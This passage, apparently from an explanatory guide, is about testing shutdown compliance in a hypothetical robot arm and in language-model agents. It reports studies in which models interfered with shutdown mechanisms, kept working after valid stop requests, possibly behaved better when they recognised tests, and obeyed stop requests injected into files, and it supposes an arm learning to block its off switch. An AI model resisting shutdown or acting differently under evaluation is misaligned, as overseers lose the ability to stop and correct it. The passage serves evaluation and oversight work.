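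The test also needs to give the arm a chance to prevent the stop. *ShutdownMod*, which tests language models, records only what an agent does after a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that kept its operator from making the request would get a perfect score. For the coffee arm, the builder can put the switch and a simulated person within the arm's reach and count how often the arm gets in the person's way.

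The builder should repeat the tests after each round of learning from interventions, because each round produces a new policy. Each repeat should include some new kitchen layouts, and the builder should keep stops made during testing out of the training data. Otherwise the arm may learn to behave well only in the test.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the arm doesn't resist in any of 300 independent trials. If its true rate of resistance is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is therefore about 1%. If a thousand homes each stop their arm once a day, a 1% rate would mean about ten resisted stops a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without resistance.

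The trials also have to be independent. If the tester ran 30 trials in each of ten kitchens, and the layout determines whether the arm resists, the test has only ten independent results. The upper bound on the share of kitchens where the arm resists is then 26%.

Spreading the trials over many conditions has a similar effect. Three moments, three people and three kinds of stop make 27 combinations, so 300 trials allow about 11 for each. If the agent never resists in the 11 trials of one combination, the upper bound on its rate of resistance for that combination is still about 24%. It is sensible to try every combination a few times and then use most of the remaining trials on those that look worst or where resistance would do the most harm.

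Testing an agent many times under one condition doesn't show whether it will stop under another. In one version of the *ShutdownMod* tests, Grok 4.6 complied with all 300 stop requests on one set of software tasks, but failed to comply with 22 of 300 (7.3%) on another set with the same requests. The reported 95% interval for the failure rate on the first set is 0% to 0%, because the method resamples the observed results, which included no failures. The 300 requests also came from only 50 tasks. If each task counts as one independent result, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% of tasks of that kind.

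### How language models respond to a stop

Most measurements so far come from language-model agents, which work on a computer by writing commands. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Rates varied widely between models, and some interfered in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

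The strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown all affected how often models obeyed it. They obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it is inconvenient for operators because the system prompt is the natural place for such a rule.

*ShutdownMod* tested seven mostly newer models in October 2026. It replays a recording of an agent's work, inserts a stop request and records the response. In the main tests, the models could check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from the trusted operator. Each model was tested with six wordings of the request, at ten positions, in 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. Refusing, postponing or continuing to work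 all counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rates were 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, 3.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

A smaller set of tests left out the signature check. The table shows the percentage of requests with which each model didn't comply:

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
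|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

These rates are mostly far below 97%, but they don't show that newer models are safer. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a shutdown mechanism they could interfere with, whereas *ShutdownMod* gave them only a request to answer.

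Wording changed the results here too. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 6.1% of all requests, but with 18.2% of those that simply told it to stop. The effect of when the request came depended on the tasks. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the work to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5% around the middle, and in the developers' sessions it hardly changed.

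Without the signature check, the model carried on with the task in 77% of non-compliant responses and did not openly refuse or postpone stopping. A tester who counts only refusals would miss most of this non-compliance.

Some models also stopped when they shouldn't have. The researchers hid a stop request that had no authority in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok in 15, while Fable stopped in one and Qwen in none. An agent that obeys every stop request can therefore look safe in a shutdown test even though it is easy to sabotage.

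Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings averaged 0.79 for the developers' sessions, about the same as for real use, and at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks. Recordings from real kitchens would probably make more convincing tests for the coffee arm than a laboratory would.

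### Why models carry on

Researchers have three main explanations, and more than one may be true:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded finished tasks | Putting the task first was the stated reason in 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses | Stated reasons don't establish causes, and neither study varied the training |
| The instruction was ambiguous or doubtful | Wording and placement matter, and a signature check usually helped | Some models carried on after an explicit instruction or a successful check |
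| The model tries to preserve itself | Staying on helps with most goals, so theory predicts it | The same behaviour would result from wanting to finish the task |

Ambiguity explains part of the behaviour. In 39% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious. In about 18% of those in the developers' sessions, it agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. But 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid.

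Much of the remaining evidence fits the explanation that agents resist shutdown because they were rewarded for completing tasks. For example, when Kimi was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and then ordered to stop, it hurried to finish. The evidence for self-preservation is weaker. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* points out that choosing to stay on in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive or objective to survive. In informal tests, telling earlier models that they would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance when the prompt also said that allowing the shutdown would earn the points.

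A tester could separate the two by also stopping the agent when it has nothing left to finish. If the coffee arm resists a stop only while it is carrying a cup, the delivery reward is the likely cause. If it also resists when the cup is already on the table, the tester should first check whether the arm expects reward from later trips.

### Why fewer interventions may not mean improvement

Once the arm is in use, the easiest number to track is how often people intervene. A falling number looks like progress, but it depends on how often people notice a failure as well as on how often the arm fails. Suppose people intervene only when something is wrong:

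| | First week | Eighth week |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trips that go wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Share of these that people catch | 80% | 20% |
| Interventions | 80 | 20 |
| Failures nobody catches | 20 | 80 |

Interventions fall by three quarters although the arm is no better, and four times as many failures go uncorrected.

People may catch fewer problems because they have stopped watching. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and supervising a mostly reliable arm requires it. People may also fail to stop a machine in an obvious emergency. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died.

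Failures may also become harder to see. A robot arm that learns from interventions learns to avoid the mistakes that people notice. It may stop moving over the laptop but keep dripping coffee behind the screen, because nobody has corrected that. And if the arm has learned to block the switch, the number of interventions falls because people can't stop it.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI systems caused harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. The absence of a stop is therefore poor evidence that a system did no harm. Because the sample includes only harmful incidents, the figure doesn't show how often an uninterrupted system goes wrong. Reducing interventions can also be the wrong goal. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may save money, but that withholding help a robot needs can make it less safe or leave the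 task unfinished.

To check for this, the builder picks trips at random from those on which nobody intervened and has someone judge their outcomes by looking at the recordings, the keyboard and the table, preferably without knowing which week each trip came from. In the example, a review of 200 such trips from each week would find about 4 failures in the first week and 16 in the eighth, which scales up to about 18 and 78 across all uninterrupted trips. Adding the 80 and 20 failures that people caught gives about 98 in both weeks, so the arm has not improved.

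This works only if the reviewer can see failures that the person in the kitchen missed. The reviewer may need photographs from before and after the trip or data from the arm's sensors. The builder can measure people's attention directly by occasionally sending an empty cup on an obviously wrong but harmless route. If people stop 16 of 20 such trips in the first week and 4 of 20 in the eighth, the count is falling because they are watching less closely.
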